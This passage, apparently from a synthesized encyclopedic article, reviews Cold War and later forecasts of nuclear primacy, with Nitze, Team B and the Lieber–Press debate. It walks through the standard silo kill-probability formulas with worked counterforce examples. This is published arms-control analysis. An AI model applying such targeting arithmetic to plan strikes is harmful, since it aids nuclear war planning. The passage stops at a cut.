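# Past predictions of imminent nuclear primacy and how they fared

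## What a disarming first strike requires

Nuclear primacy is a country's ability to destroy an adversary's means of nuclear retaliation in a first strike. Since the 1970s, analysts and governments have warned several times that a country was close to achieving it, or to taking a large step towards it. From the mid-1970s, American officials and defence analysts warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period opening in the early 1980s in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. During the 1980s, Soviet planners feared that the US Navy could hunt down their missile submarines. In March 2006, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China with a first strike.

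No war has settled any of these claims, so the evidence comes from force data, declassified records and what the threatened governments did next. Some writers now make a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, and the older forecasts are the closest thing to a track record for that claim.

### The basic terms

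A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. According to *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a Princeton dissertation on how nuclear rivals judge their own vulnerability, this capability depends on the mix of weapons a country has, where it bases them and how alert it keeps them. When two rivals both have it, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Lieber and Press date MAD between the United States and the Soviet Union to the early 1960s. Other scholars date it to the end of that decade, when the Soviet arsenal approached the American one in size.

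The American nuclear triad consists of long-range bombers, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles (SSBNs). The United States keeps its ICBMs in hardened silos, while some other countries also use mobile launchers. A silo resists blast, a submarine or mobile launcher hides, and a bomber on alert can take off before the warheads land. An attacker therefore needs different tools for each leg of the triad and has to use them at nearly the same moment. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, Lieber and Press sort the defender's methods into hardening, concealment and redundancy. Redundancy means having a force so large and varied that some of it will survive.

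Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A country can seek a large counterforce capability without expecting to disarm its enemy. According to Blair and Chen's *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), American war plans called for destroying at least 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets in each of four categories: nuclear forces, conventional forces, war industry and leadership. Even this aggressive requirement allowed for some Soviet weapons to survive.

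Primacy is a stricter standard. Lieber and Press define it as the "ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces", which removes any possibility of retaliation. An early response, *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), pointed out that they meant "all" literally, as every Russian strategic launcher. *The End of MAD?* (2006), their academic version of the argument, uses primacy more loosely to mean that the United States "could conceivably disarm" the long-range arsenals of Russia and China. That wording leaves out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. In an exchange of letters by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), the strategist James Wirtz pointed out that Russia could fire hundreds of these weapons at bases and ports in Europe and Japan after losing its entire strategic force.

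### Five conditions that have to hold together

To disarm an opponent, an attacker has to find every weapon, hit it before its owner can launch it, stop whatever survives, and be confident beforehand of doing all this. These conditions trade off to some degree. An attacker with a good missile defence could miss a few silos, and would not need the defence if the strike destroyed every weapon.

Silos and bomber bases do not move, so the hard part is finding submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers. According to the Belfer Center brief, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors for the task. In the 1980s the Soviets feared that anti-submarine warfare (ASW), the detection, tracking and destruction of submarines, could expose their missile submarines,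 which rely almost wholly on staying hidden. According to the same brief, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

The window of vulnerability was a worry that Soviet missiles could hit American silos, whose locations Soviet planners already knew. American analysts were alarmed by improving accuracy together with MIRVs, multiple warheads on a single missile that can each go to a different target, because one such missile can threaten many silos. The chance of destroying a given silo depends on the warhead's accuracy and yield and on the silo's strength. Lieber and Press estimate that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017.

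Even very good odds against each target don't ensure that a strike destroys them all. If a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 silos, and the outcomes are independent, two silos survive on average and the chance of destroying every one is only about 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰). Planners respond by adding warheads. Blair and Chen report that as late as 1991 the American war plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar north of Moscow.

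A disarming first strike must also destroy the enemy's missiles before they can be launched. An ICBM takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for launch on warning, or firing one's missiles after detecting an attack and before its warheads land. Blair and Chen argue that a first strike lost much of its use once both superpowers had credible options for doing this, in the 1970s and 1980s, because the warheads would fall on empty silos. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, but for most of the Cold War they lacked the accuracy and yield to destroy hard targets. In Blair and Chen's account, this changed from 1992, when the United States began deploying submarine missiles that could destroy such targets, and Russia could no longer count on launching in time even if its warning system worked. Blair and Chen wrote as critics of the primacy thesis,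 so this concession carries some weight. China had little chance of launching in time. Lieber and Press counted 18 Chinese ICBMs able to reach the United States in 2006, all of them unfuelled and with their warheads in storage, and fuelling took about two hours.

Warheads that survive a first strike must still receive an order to fire and get past the attacker's defences, but even a small number of survivors makes a disarming strike hard to achieve. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of a thousand warheads would leave a hundred, and Wirtz cites a 1986 estimate that a hundred one-megaton warheads, aimed at American cities for the greatest effect, could promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people. An attacker might instead target the command system so that surviving missiles receive no orders to fire. Lieber and Press left Russian command posts out of their 2006 simulation and thought this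 made their result cautious, but Wirtz thought it would give the Russians a chance to organise a ragged response. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016) widened the claim to "strategic primacy", which relies on missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, cyber operations and precise conventional weapons as well as nuclear warheads.

The attacker has to know all this before firing and cannot rehearse it in an exercise. Blair and Chen thought that American missiles would probably arrive before Russia could launch on warning, but only by seconds to a few minutes, and they concluded that no conservative planner on either side could predict the outcome. Lieber and Press themselves wrote that a strike would not be guaranteed to work. When Wirtz objected that their result came from their assumptions, they replied that they had varied the accuracy and reliability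 of American weapons and reported the results. That reply is fair about hardware but less adequate for the assumption Wirtz challenged most strongly, that the United States could ready its whole force while Russia noticed nothing and kept its submarines in port and its mobile missiles in garrison.

Wirtz also raised a problem of timing. A rival may leave its forces exposed in quiet times, when no leader has a reason to attack it. A crisis may provide a reason, but by then both sides will probably have alerted their forces, sent submarines to sea and moved missiles out of their garrisons. Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not normally accept exposure to surprise attack in peacetime, least of all Russia after the German invasion of June 1941, and that better American sensors might soon make dispersal inadequate. They thought China would gain little by alerting its missiles.

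The 2006 thesis was by far the most ambitious of the three forecasts. Its claim was that the United States could meet all three conditions against every leg of the Russian force, by finding the weapons, hitting them and doing so before Russia could launch. The warnings of the 1970s and 1980s each rested on one condition and mostly concerned one leg.

### A vulnerable leg, a vulnerable force and a usable advantage

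A country can lose most of its silos and still retaliate from its submarines. People arguing about nuclear vulnerability easily confuse three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that one leg of the triad is vulnerable, that the whole force is vulnerable, and that a leader would act on the vulnerability or gain leverage from it.

The American worry of the 1970s was about one leg of the nuclear force, the land-based missiles. Their loss would endanger the country only if one also accepted an argument about what a president would do with the remaining forces. Paul Nitze, a senior official under presidents of both parties, supplied much of that argument. *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction* (Castillo 2021) quotes him as saying that going after enemy cities once deterrence had failed would be "suicidal". If so, a president without accurate land-based missiles might have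 weapons but no sensible way to use them. This is a claim about a leader's choices, so counting silos cannot establish it. The 2006 thesis, by contrast, was about the whole force. Soviet fears for the submarines fall somewhere between the two, because American missiles were also becoming more dangerous to Soviet silos in those years.

Tom Sauer, another of the correspondents in the exchange with Lieber and Press, doubted that a leader would act on such an advantage. He held that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is a sufficient deterrent, since he could hardly imagine stakes worth the certain loss of a major city. Wirtz thought "even a remote possibility" of retaliation would be enough. Lieber and Press replied that governments in the two world wars took gambles that led to far greater losses than a single city. They also pointed to the 1950s, when the United States planned an enormous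 nuclear attack on the communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe looked imminent, without ever being certain of escaping retaliation. The 1950s are the better evidence, because American planners had a fair idea of what one bomb does to a city, while the governments of 1914 did not know what they were about to lose. But the plan was a response to an expected invasion, so it is weak evidence of whether a president would attack simply because the odds looked good.

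Whether nuclear superiority gives a country leverage short of war is just as contested. Jeffrey Lantis, opening the Lantis and colleagues exchange, observed that overwhelming nuclear superiority had not stopped the Iranian or North Korean programmes or brought Saddam Hussein to terms. Lieber and Press called his verdict premature and pointed to Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and to Cuba in 1962, where in their view American superiority forced the Soviet Union to back down. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so that case is a poor test of whether the nuclear balance mattered. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the standard reading of Cuba and three other crises, and accuses believers in superiority of neglecting the declassified record or reading it selectively.

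Castillo grants that the United States might have escaped assured destruction late in the Cold War, but only to reach a middle ground he calls "mutually assured retaliation", where the weaker side can no longer destroy the stronger but can still hurt it terribly. He doubts that this would have helped the United States much in a crisis. He also thinks it could be more dangerous than MAD, because striking first would then bring some advantage and both sides would know it.

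### How hard is it to keep a second strike?

A long dispute among political scientists underlies the three forecasts. Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and others developed the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to this theory, nuclear weapons are so destructive, and enough of them so easy to protect, that a disarming strike against a large arsenal cannot succeed. The theory also holds that building more weapons does not change this. Jervis's phrase was that "MAD is a fact, not a policy", meaning that mutual assured destruction persists even if governments dislike it or plan around it.

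Brendan Rittenhouse Green thinks the balance was more delicate. In a reply to reviewers of his book *The Revolution that Failed*, part of a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Thomas Mahnken, he argues that technology keeps shifting the balance, and that governments that expect ambiguous crises (over Berlin then, or Taiwan now) have good reason to seek an advantage in peacetime. His evidence comes largely from declassified American records of 1969 to 1979, which show that officials competed because they doubted the stalemate would last. Milne found similar doubts on both sides. She concludes that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither superpower ever reached a steady consensus that mutual vulnerability would persist.

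Scott Sagan, one of the reviewers, objected that Jervis and Waltz were giving advice and knew that Washington was not taking it. Green replied that if the advice was right, some irrational force must explain why governments kept ignoring it, and that the usual explanations, such as military bureaucracies and congressional interests, do not fit his documents. Sagan's objection still applies to the forecasts, because records of official anxiety show what people believed about their arsenals, which can be secure even when officials worry about them. Green's claim about the actual balance is fairly modest, since he thinks the United States came close to escaping stalemate during the Cold War but did not manage it.

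Lieber and Press are closer to Green's view. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent" because sensors and accuracy keep improving. But they accept that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given time and motivation. So the two camps disagree less about whether a second strike is possible than about how much continual work it takes to keep it possible, and how long a government can neglect that work before a rival has a chance to disarm it.

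If Jervis and Waltz are right, a forecast of primacy that did not come true was wrong from the start, and the threatened government could have ignored it. But if Green or Lieber and Press are right, the forecast may have failed because that government took it seriously and spent money on submarines, mobile launchers or new silos in time.

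## How the odds of destroying missile silos are calculated

Analysts in the 1970s and 1980s used two short formulas and an estimate of missile reliability to calculate how many silos would survive an attack. The results caused much of the alarm about American silos.

### The two formulas

A nuclear explosion destroys a silo mainly through its shock wave. Silo hardness is the overpressure (pressure above that of the ordinary atmosphere) that a silo can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which a warhead still produces enough overpressure to destroy the silo:

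lethal radius in nautical miles = 2.62 × (yield in megatons)^(1/3) ÷ (hardness in psi)^(1/3)

The formula uses cube roots because, at such short range, overpressure rises roughly in proportion to the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and falls roughly with the cube of the distance. Doubling the lethal radius therefore takes eight times the yield. For a half-megaton warhead and a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, the formula gives a lethal radius of about 306 metres. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, put it at roughly 300 metres.

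Warheads aimed at one point scatter around it. Half of them land within the circular error probable (CEP), so a smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the silo is 50 percent by definition. It rises to 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP and falls to 16 percent when it is half the CEP. The formula is simplified because it counts every silo inside the lethal radius as destroyed and every silo outside it as intact.

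The analyst then multiplies the chance that the warhead destroys the silo by the missile's reliability, the chance that everything from launch to detonation works. If two warheads target the same silo, the analyst multiplies the silo's chances of surviving each one, so a silo with a 40 percent chance of surviving each warhead has a 16 percent chance of surviving both.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical attack with round numbers, an attacker fires two half-megaton warheads, from different missiles, at each of 1,000 silos hardened to 1,500 psi. Each missile is 85 percent reliable. The lethal radius is 0.182 nautical miles, or 336 metres.

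Suppose the CEP is 250 metres. The lethal radius is then 1.35 times the CEP, and the square of that is 1.81. One working warhead has a 72 percent chance of destroying its silo, which falls to 61 percent after allowing for reliability. The silo has a 39 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 15 percent chance of surviving two, so about 150 of the 1,000 silos survive. Less accurate missiles do far worse:

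| CEP | Kill probability, one working warhead | After 85 percent reliability | Silos surviving two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 72% | 61% | about 150 |
| 370 metres | 44% | 37% | about 400 |
| 700 metres | 15% | 13% | about 760 |

Accuracy matters much more than yield in this calculation. With a CEP of 370 metres, doubling the yield of every warhead would cut the number of surviving silos from about 400 to about 240. Halving the CEP instead would cut it to about 55, which would otherwise require warheads eight times as powerful. This is why improved Soviet guidance caused so much concern in Washington. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system in the autumn of 1977, and simplified calculations then showed that enough missiles equipped with it could destroy most of the American land-based force.

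But accuracy cannot make up for missiles that fail. Even with perfect aim, if the missiles are 85 percent reliable, both warheads fail at about 2 percent of the silos, leaving 22 or 23 intact.

### Errors that all the missiles share

Bunn and Tsipis started from a calculation that was widely circulated at the time. They assumed that each of the six warheads on the Soviet SS-19 missile had a yield of 550 kilotons and a CEP of about 250 metres. The targets were the 1,000 silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Most estimates put the silos' hardness at up to 2,000 psi. With perfect reliability, one warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo and two had an 86 percent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, the two-warhead figure fell to 72 percent, close to the 70 to 75 percent that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing. The two formulas above give all three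 figures to within about a percentage point.

These results are averages, and they depend on each warhead succeeding or failing independently of the others. If that holds, chance hardly affects the result of so large an attack. In the worked example with a CEP of 250 metres, the number of surviving silos would typically be within about a dozen of 154. But an error that affects every missile does not average out. If the attacker believes the CEP is 250 metres and it is really 370, about 400 silos survive instead of 150. Bunn and Tsipis compare independent failures to two thousand rolls of two dice, which will come out near the average, and a shared error to a single roll, which may easily give a two or a twelve.

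Reliability raises the same problem. According to a memoir by the Air Force official Ernest Fitzgerald, retold in The New York Review of Books in November 1980, the general in charge of the new Minuteman II admitted at a Pentagon meeting in January 1967 that about 40 percent of the missiles were out of action, and it emerged that their guidance systems had failed. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, adds that four successive attempts to launch a Minuteman from an operational silo failed in the late 1960s. A shared defect also removes much of the benefit of a second warhead. If the two missiles aimed at each silo in the worked example always worked or failed together, about 220 silos would survive rather than 150.

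### Aiming bias over the pole

The CEP measures how tightly warheads cluster, but the cluster may not be centred on the target. Engineers call the distance between its centre and the target the bias. Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, told The New York Review of Books that bias might spoil an attack because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ever fired a missile north over the pole, as both would in a war. The United States tested its missiles westward from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet Union tested eastward towards Kamchatka. Engineers corrected the bias by adjusting the guidance after test shots, but it changed with every new missile and every new range, and nobody had managed to calculate it beforehand.

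Gravity is one source of bias, because an inertial guidance system cannot distinguish gravity from the missile's own acceleration and so needs an accurate map of the earth's gravitational field. Weather is another source of bias. The same article cites a calculation that a 180-knot jet stream could push a warhead 1,065 feet (about 325 metres) off target, which is almost the whole lethal radius in the worked example. A planner with a weather forecast could correct for some of this error.

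Alan MacLaren, an Air Force colonel, replied that such effects were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". But Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that neither side could be confident enough of its missiles' accuracy to launch a first strike. According to Leitenberg, Schlesinger said accuracy could worsen by 0.2 nautical miles, about 370 metres, under operational conditions.

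Garwin concluded that a country unsure of hitting the silos had no reason to try. Bunn and Tsipis's results support a weaker conclusion, that a bias greatly reduces the share of silos destroyed only when it approaches the lethal radius. They found that a bias under about 100 metres made almost no difference, because the warhead would usually still land close enough to destroy the silo. A bias of about 280 metres reduced the share destroyed from 72 to 50 percent. They thought that testing could remove the largest errors in the guidance system, but that errors from gravity, weather and mistaken target positions would still affect whole groups of missiles.

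### Uncertain hardness and yield

Nobody has tested a modern silo against a nuclear explosion, so estimates of hardness come from structural theory and from scale models tested with chemical explosives. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, when their hardest targets were about a tenth as strong as later silos. Bunn and Tsipis report that few measurements exist above 200 psi and even fewer above 500.

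Leitenberg doubts claims that new Soviet silos could withstand 4,000 to 6,000 psi, because a silo close enough to an explosion to experience such pressures would probably be in the crater or its rim, where it would be destroyed however much concrete protected it.

An attacker knows its own warheads better than it knows the enemy's silos, while the defender has to estimate the attacker's warheads from afar. According to Leitenberg, American estimates of the yield of an important Soviet warhead, carried by the ten-warhead SS-18 missile, fell from 3 megatons to about 500 kilotons within several years. By the first formula, that change alone reduces the lethal radius by 45 percent.

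Smaller errors in estimating silo hardness have a limited effect because the cube root dampens them. Bunn and Tsipis found that silos 20 percent harder than expected would lower the share destroyed from 72 to 68 percent, while a CEP only 10 percent larger than expected would lower it to 66 percent.

### Fratricide and timing

Fratricide is the destruction or deflection of an incoming warhead by the explosion of an earlier one. Because of it, an attacker sending two warheads to each silo has no good interval to leave between them. If both arrive together, radiation from the first explosion destroys the second warhead. If the second arrives several seconds later, it meets the fireball, violent winds and debris.

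After a nuclear explosion, particles large enough to destroy another warhead can take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground. A warhead enters the dust cloud at about six kilometres per second, so hitting a particle of several grams would probably destroy it, and finer dust would wear away its nose cone and make it less accurate. Minuteman silos stood about eight kilometres apart, close enough for the clouds from neighbouring explosions to merge within ten minutes.

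No country has tested fratricide, so every figure for it is a rough guess. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that a second wave arriving ten minutes after the first would lose 5 percent of its warheads outright, and that dust and wind would double the part of the CEP due to re-entry. These assumptions lowered their estimate of the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 65 percent. They thought the assumptions were generous to the attacker.

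Fratricide matters less when warheads are very accurate. If the first warhead explodes, it will usually have destroyed the silo, and if it fails to explode, it leaves no cloud to interfere with the second. Lieber and Press later thought the problem had become minor, largely for this reason.

But waiting for the debris to fall gives the defender time to launch. If warheads are 75 percent reliable, a quarter of the first wave fails to explode over its target silos, and the missiles in those silos could be launched before the second wave arrives. A rising missile moves slowly enough that the dust does it little harm. Allowing for both these launches and fratricide, Bunn and Tsipis put the share destroyed at 56 percent. The attacker might keep exploding warheads above the silos to destroy missiles as they rose, a tactic known as pindown, but that requires extra warheads and more careful timing.

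American bombers made a Soviet attack even harder to time. Some were on 15-minute alert, so only submarine missiles fired from nearby could hit them on the ground. Soviet submarine missiles of the early 1980s were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so attacking the silos required slower ICBMs. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

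### What the uncertainties add up to

Bunn and Tsipis calculated each problem separately and then combined them. All their figures are for two SS-19 warheads on each Minuteman silo:

| Conditions of the attack | Share of silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| 75 percent reliability, everything else as expected | 72% |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| CEP 10 percent larger | 66% |
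| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Light fratricide | 65% |
| Light fratricide, and some missiles escape between waves | 56% |
| Light fratricide and all four unfavourable variations | 45% |
| The same, with a bias of about 280 metres | 31% |

They accepted that everything was unlikely to go wrong at once. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy 50 to 90 percent of the American ICBM force, and that a Soviet planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half. In a later study that Leitenberg cites, Tsipis and other colleagues put the most probable result lower, at 35 to 50 percent.

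Adding a third warhead for each silo would not have helped the attacker much. In the bad case, it raised the share destroyed from 45 to 57 percent, using 1,000 more Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 more American ones. The exchange looked much better for the attacker when each silo held more warheads. The Reagan administration proposed putting 100 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, into Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them large single ones with the latest guidance, could destroy 770 MX warheads even with fratricide and unfavourable variations. The MX was meant to answer a Soviet threat to silos, but putting more warheads in each silo made the silos more attractive targets.

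### Launch on warning

All these calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, but a country that launches on warning could fire them before then. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to fire, a small part of a Soviet ICBM's flight time.

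Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, argued in 1970 that an attack on Minuteman fields would be risky and unattractive because the United States might launch the missiles before they could be destroyed. As President Carter's defense secretary, he supported including a version of this option, launch under attack, in the American war plan. Garwin also thought the option would strengthen deterrence. It would cost little because the missiles and much of the warning system already existed.

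The main objection to launch on warning was that a false warning could lead to the launch of missiles that could not be called back. On 9 November 1979 the American air defence command, NORAD, received a false warning of an attack. Nitze called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under President Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead.

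In 1979 William Odom, an official on Carter's White House staff, also objected that the warning systems were not good enough to show that American ICBMs were the target. He pointed out that the planned launch would send American missiles against Soviet silos that were already empty, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later.

The Reagan administration chose not to depend on launch on warning, but did not rule it out. Its directive on nuclear planning said the United States would not rely on such a launch irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. Bunn and Tsipis wrote in 1983 that the United States had renounced launch on warning, but that no Soviet planner could count on this. Declassified records strengthen their point, because they show that the war plan had included a launch-under-attack option since the late 1970s.

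The supporters were right about deterrence, since an attacker cannot safely assume that the defender will wait. Odom and Nitze were right that a country's second-strike capability should not depend on a president deciding within minutes, on evidence that might be wrong. A country can get most of the deterrent value from the mere possibility of a prompt launch, if enough of its forces would survive if it waited.

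### Why one estimate can worry both sides

The Congressional Research Service (1981) concluded that ICBMs had to be survivable to be consistent with the American policy of keeping a second-strike capability. Because the true Soviet CEP might be smaller than the most likely estimate, a planner applying that standard also has to calculate how many missiles would survive more accurate warheads.

This is a fair reply to Bunn and Tsipis, because most of their uncertainties could also favour the attacker. If the CEP, reliability, yield and hardness all differ from their expected values by the same margins, but this time in the attacker's favour, and fratricide does no damage, the two formulas give about 89 percent of the silos destroyed, close to the top of Bunn and Tsipis's own range. An analyst may also deliberately make assumptions that favour the attacker. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*,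 which opposes relying on a prompt launch, simulates Russian strikes with no missile failures and no fratricide, and acknowledges that this overstates the damage. If enough American weapons survive even such an attack, the president has less reason to launch quickly.

The attacker has to consider the other end of the range, where more warheads survive. Of the 2,100 warheads in the 1,000 Minuteman silos, about 220 would survive if the attack went well and about 1,150 if it went badly. Submarines at sea and any bombers that had taken off would add to those totals. A defender planning for the lower figure could reasonably ask for better silos, while a Soviet leader planning for the higher one could reasonably decide never to attack, even though both used the same formulas for the same missiles. The subtitle of John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin's 1976 paper on strategic vulnerability, *The Balance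 Between Prudence and Paranoia*, describes the defender's difficulty well.

Official estimates usually accounted only for the defender's uncertainty. Leitenberg describes an Air Force paper of May 1983 that estimated that 10 to 35 percent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack that year, falling to 1 to 7 percent by 1989. The range covered American uncertainty about Soviet yield, accuracy and reliability but, as the paper noted, not Soviet uncertainties, such as whether the United States would launch during the attack. Figures like these are useful for deciding whether to pay for stronger silos, but they are poor evidence that the Soviet Union would expect an attack to succeed.

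Better accuracy could narrow the gap between the two sides' calculations. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that if the Soviet CEP fell by half, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of the Minuteman force, even with some fratricide and unfavourable variations. They noted that missile accuracy had roughly doubled every seven years, and thought the Soviet Union might reach this level in the late 1980s or the 1990s. The strength of the warning therefore depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force.

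## The window of vulnerability and the overestimate of Soviet missiles

The fear for the Minuteman silos grew out of a real Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs with MIRVs in 1974 and soon had three types in service: the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with eight. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads. The Soviet Union matched that number around the same time and kept adding about 500 warheads a year.

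American intelligence agencies could count these missiles fairly easily, but judging their accuracy was much harder. In 1974 the agencies believed that the new missiles had a CEP of 470 metres at best, and that the next generation, expected in the early 1980s, might improve this to 280 metres. On those figures the Soviet Union would not seriously threaten American silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. Pavel Podvig, a Stanford researcher, later compared the American estimates with Soviet documents in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. His findings suggest that the 1974 forecast was close to the truth, but a far more alarming one replaced it within five years.

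### Nitze and the forces left after an exchange

Paul Nitze resigned from the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in June 1974, after five years. In January 1976 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs*, which also appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). He argued that the SALT agreements were not restraining the Soviet Union. He expected it to seek a superiority "designed to produce a theoretical war-winning capability", and thought that with such a capability it would press harder against American interests around the world.

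Nitze compared the forces that each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. His main measure was throw weight, the payload that a country's missiles can lift. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, and an attack would widen the gap because MIRVs, multiple warheads on a single missile, would let the attacker destroy far more missiles than it used. Podvig quotes an assumption common in the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400. That would leave the Soviet Union with nearly 1,200 missiles and the United States with about a hundred.

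According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze's former assistant T. K. Jones compiled charts that predicted an immense Soviet lead in throw weight within ten years. Nitze proposed building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to aim at every shelter.

His measure shows how much more damage each side could do after an exchange, but a lead in leftover payload may not matter much if both sides can still destroy the other's cities. Some American experts questioned the measure's relevance at the time, but the intelligence agencies adopted similar ones in about 1976–77 and used them until 1981. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* states that it does not compare the forces remaining after a first strike.

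Nitze put his case to Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, at a meeting in Plains, Georgia, on 26 July 1976. He cited calculations that by the mid-1980s American forces retaliating after a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, later Carter's secretaries of state and defense, were among those who objected that this was a worst case based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Nitze's scenario did assume that the Soviet government would evacuate or shelter its city dwellers before the American reply arrived. Carter did not give Nitze a post after winning the election.

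### Team B

In the same year, a group of outside experts was allowed to challenge the official estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies, were underestimating Soviet progress. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board first proposed a competing analysis in August 1975. William Colby, then director of the CIA, resisted the proposal, but his successor George Bush agreed to it. Three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives, then studied the same data as the government's analysts. Together the panels became known as Team B.

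The Princeton professor Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, attributes the exercise to pressure from the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of prominent hawks founded in 1976. The Senate committee's dates show that the advisory board had the idea first, but the exercise and the Committee on the Present Danger did have people in common. Nitze was active in the latter and also sat on the advisory panel for the report on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led Van Cleave and other colleagues in writing that report. Extracts in *From the Archive* (2025) show that they looked for "persistent flaws" in NIEs from as far back as the early 1960s.

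The Senate committee assessed how well the exercise had worked, not which side was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of outside review and found the technical panels useful. It was much more critical of the objectives panel, because choosing members from one segment of opinion had settled the conclusion in advance. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, in a separate statement.

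It is hard to say how far Team B moved the estimates. After the dispute leaked to the press, one newspaper reported that the challenge had turned the NIE around completely. The Senate committee called that incorrect, and the CIA flatly denied, in a memorandum sent out with the NIE, that Team B had shaped the estimate's judgements.

Podvig thinks that Team B did influence how later NIEs assessed Soviet intentions. One of them described the Soviet goal as being to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Accuracy estimates changed only modestly, with NIEs after 1976 generally putting the CEP of the first MIRVed missiles at about 400 metres instead of 470. Under the standard formulas, assuming 400-kiloton warheads, 85 percent reliability and silos hardened to 1,500 psi, that revision raises the share of silos destroyed from about 40 to about 50 percent when two warheads are aimed at each.

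Soviet documents give these missiles a CEP of 650 to 700 metres. By the same formulas, missiles with that accuracy would destroy fewer than a quarter of the silos. Team B had therefore helped move the estimate further from the truth, although even the older figure of 470 metres overstated the missiles' accuracy if taken as the most likely value. Von Hippel says that Team B's worst-case figures skewed the CIA's later estimates. They may have, but the biggest jump in estimated accuracy came after a new round of Soviet missile tests.

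### The tests of October 1977 and the official forecasts

In October 1977 the Soviet Union began flight-testing improved versions of all three of its MIRVed missiles. American analysts had expected a more accurate generation in the early to mid-1980s, and they apparently concluded that it had arrived several years early. They estimated its CEP at 220 to 280 metres. But the missiles had changed little apart from their guidance systems and the upper stage that releases the warheads one by one, though the SS-18 now carried ten warheads.

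The forecasts then became much more specific. The Congressional Budget Office published *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* in January 1978, and two National Intelligence Estimates followed. The estimate with 1978 in its title came out in January 1979, and the one with 1981 in its title came out in March 1982.

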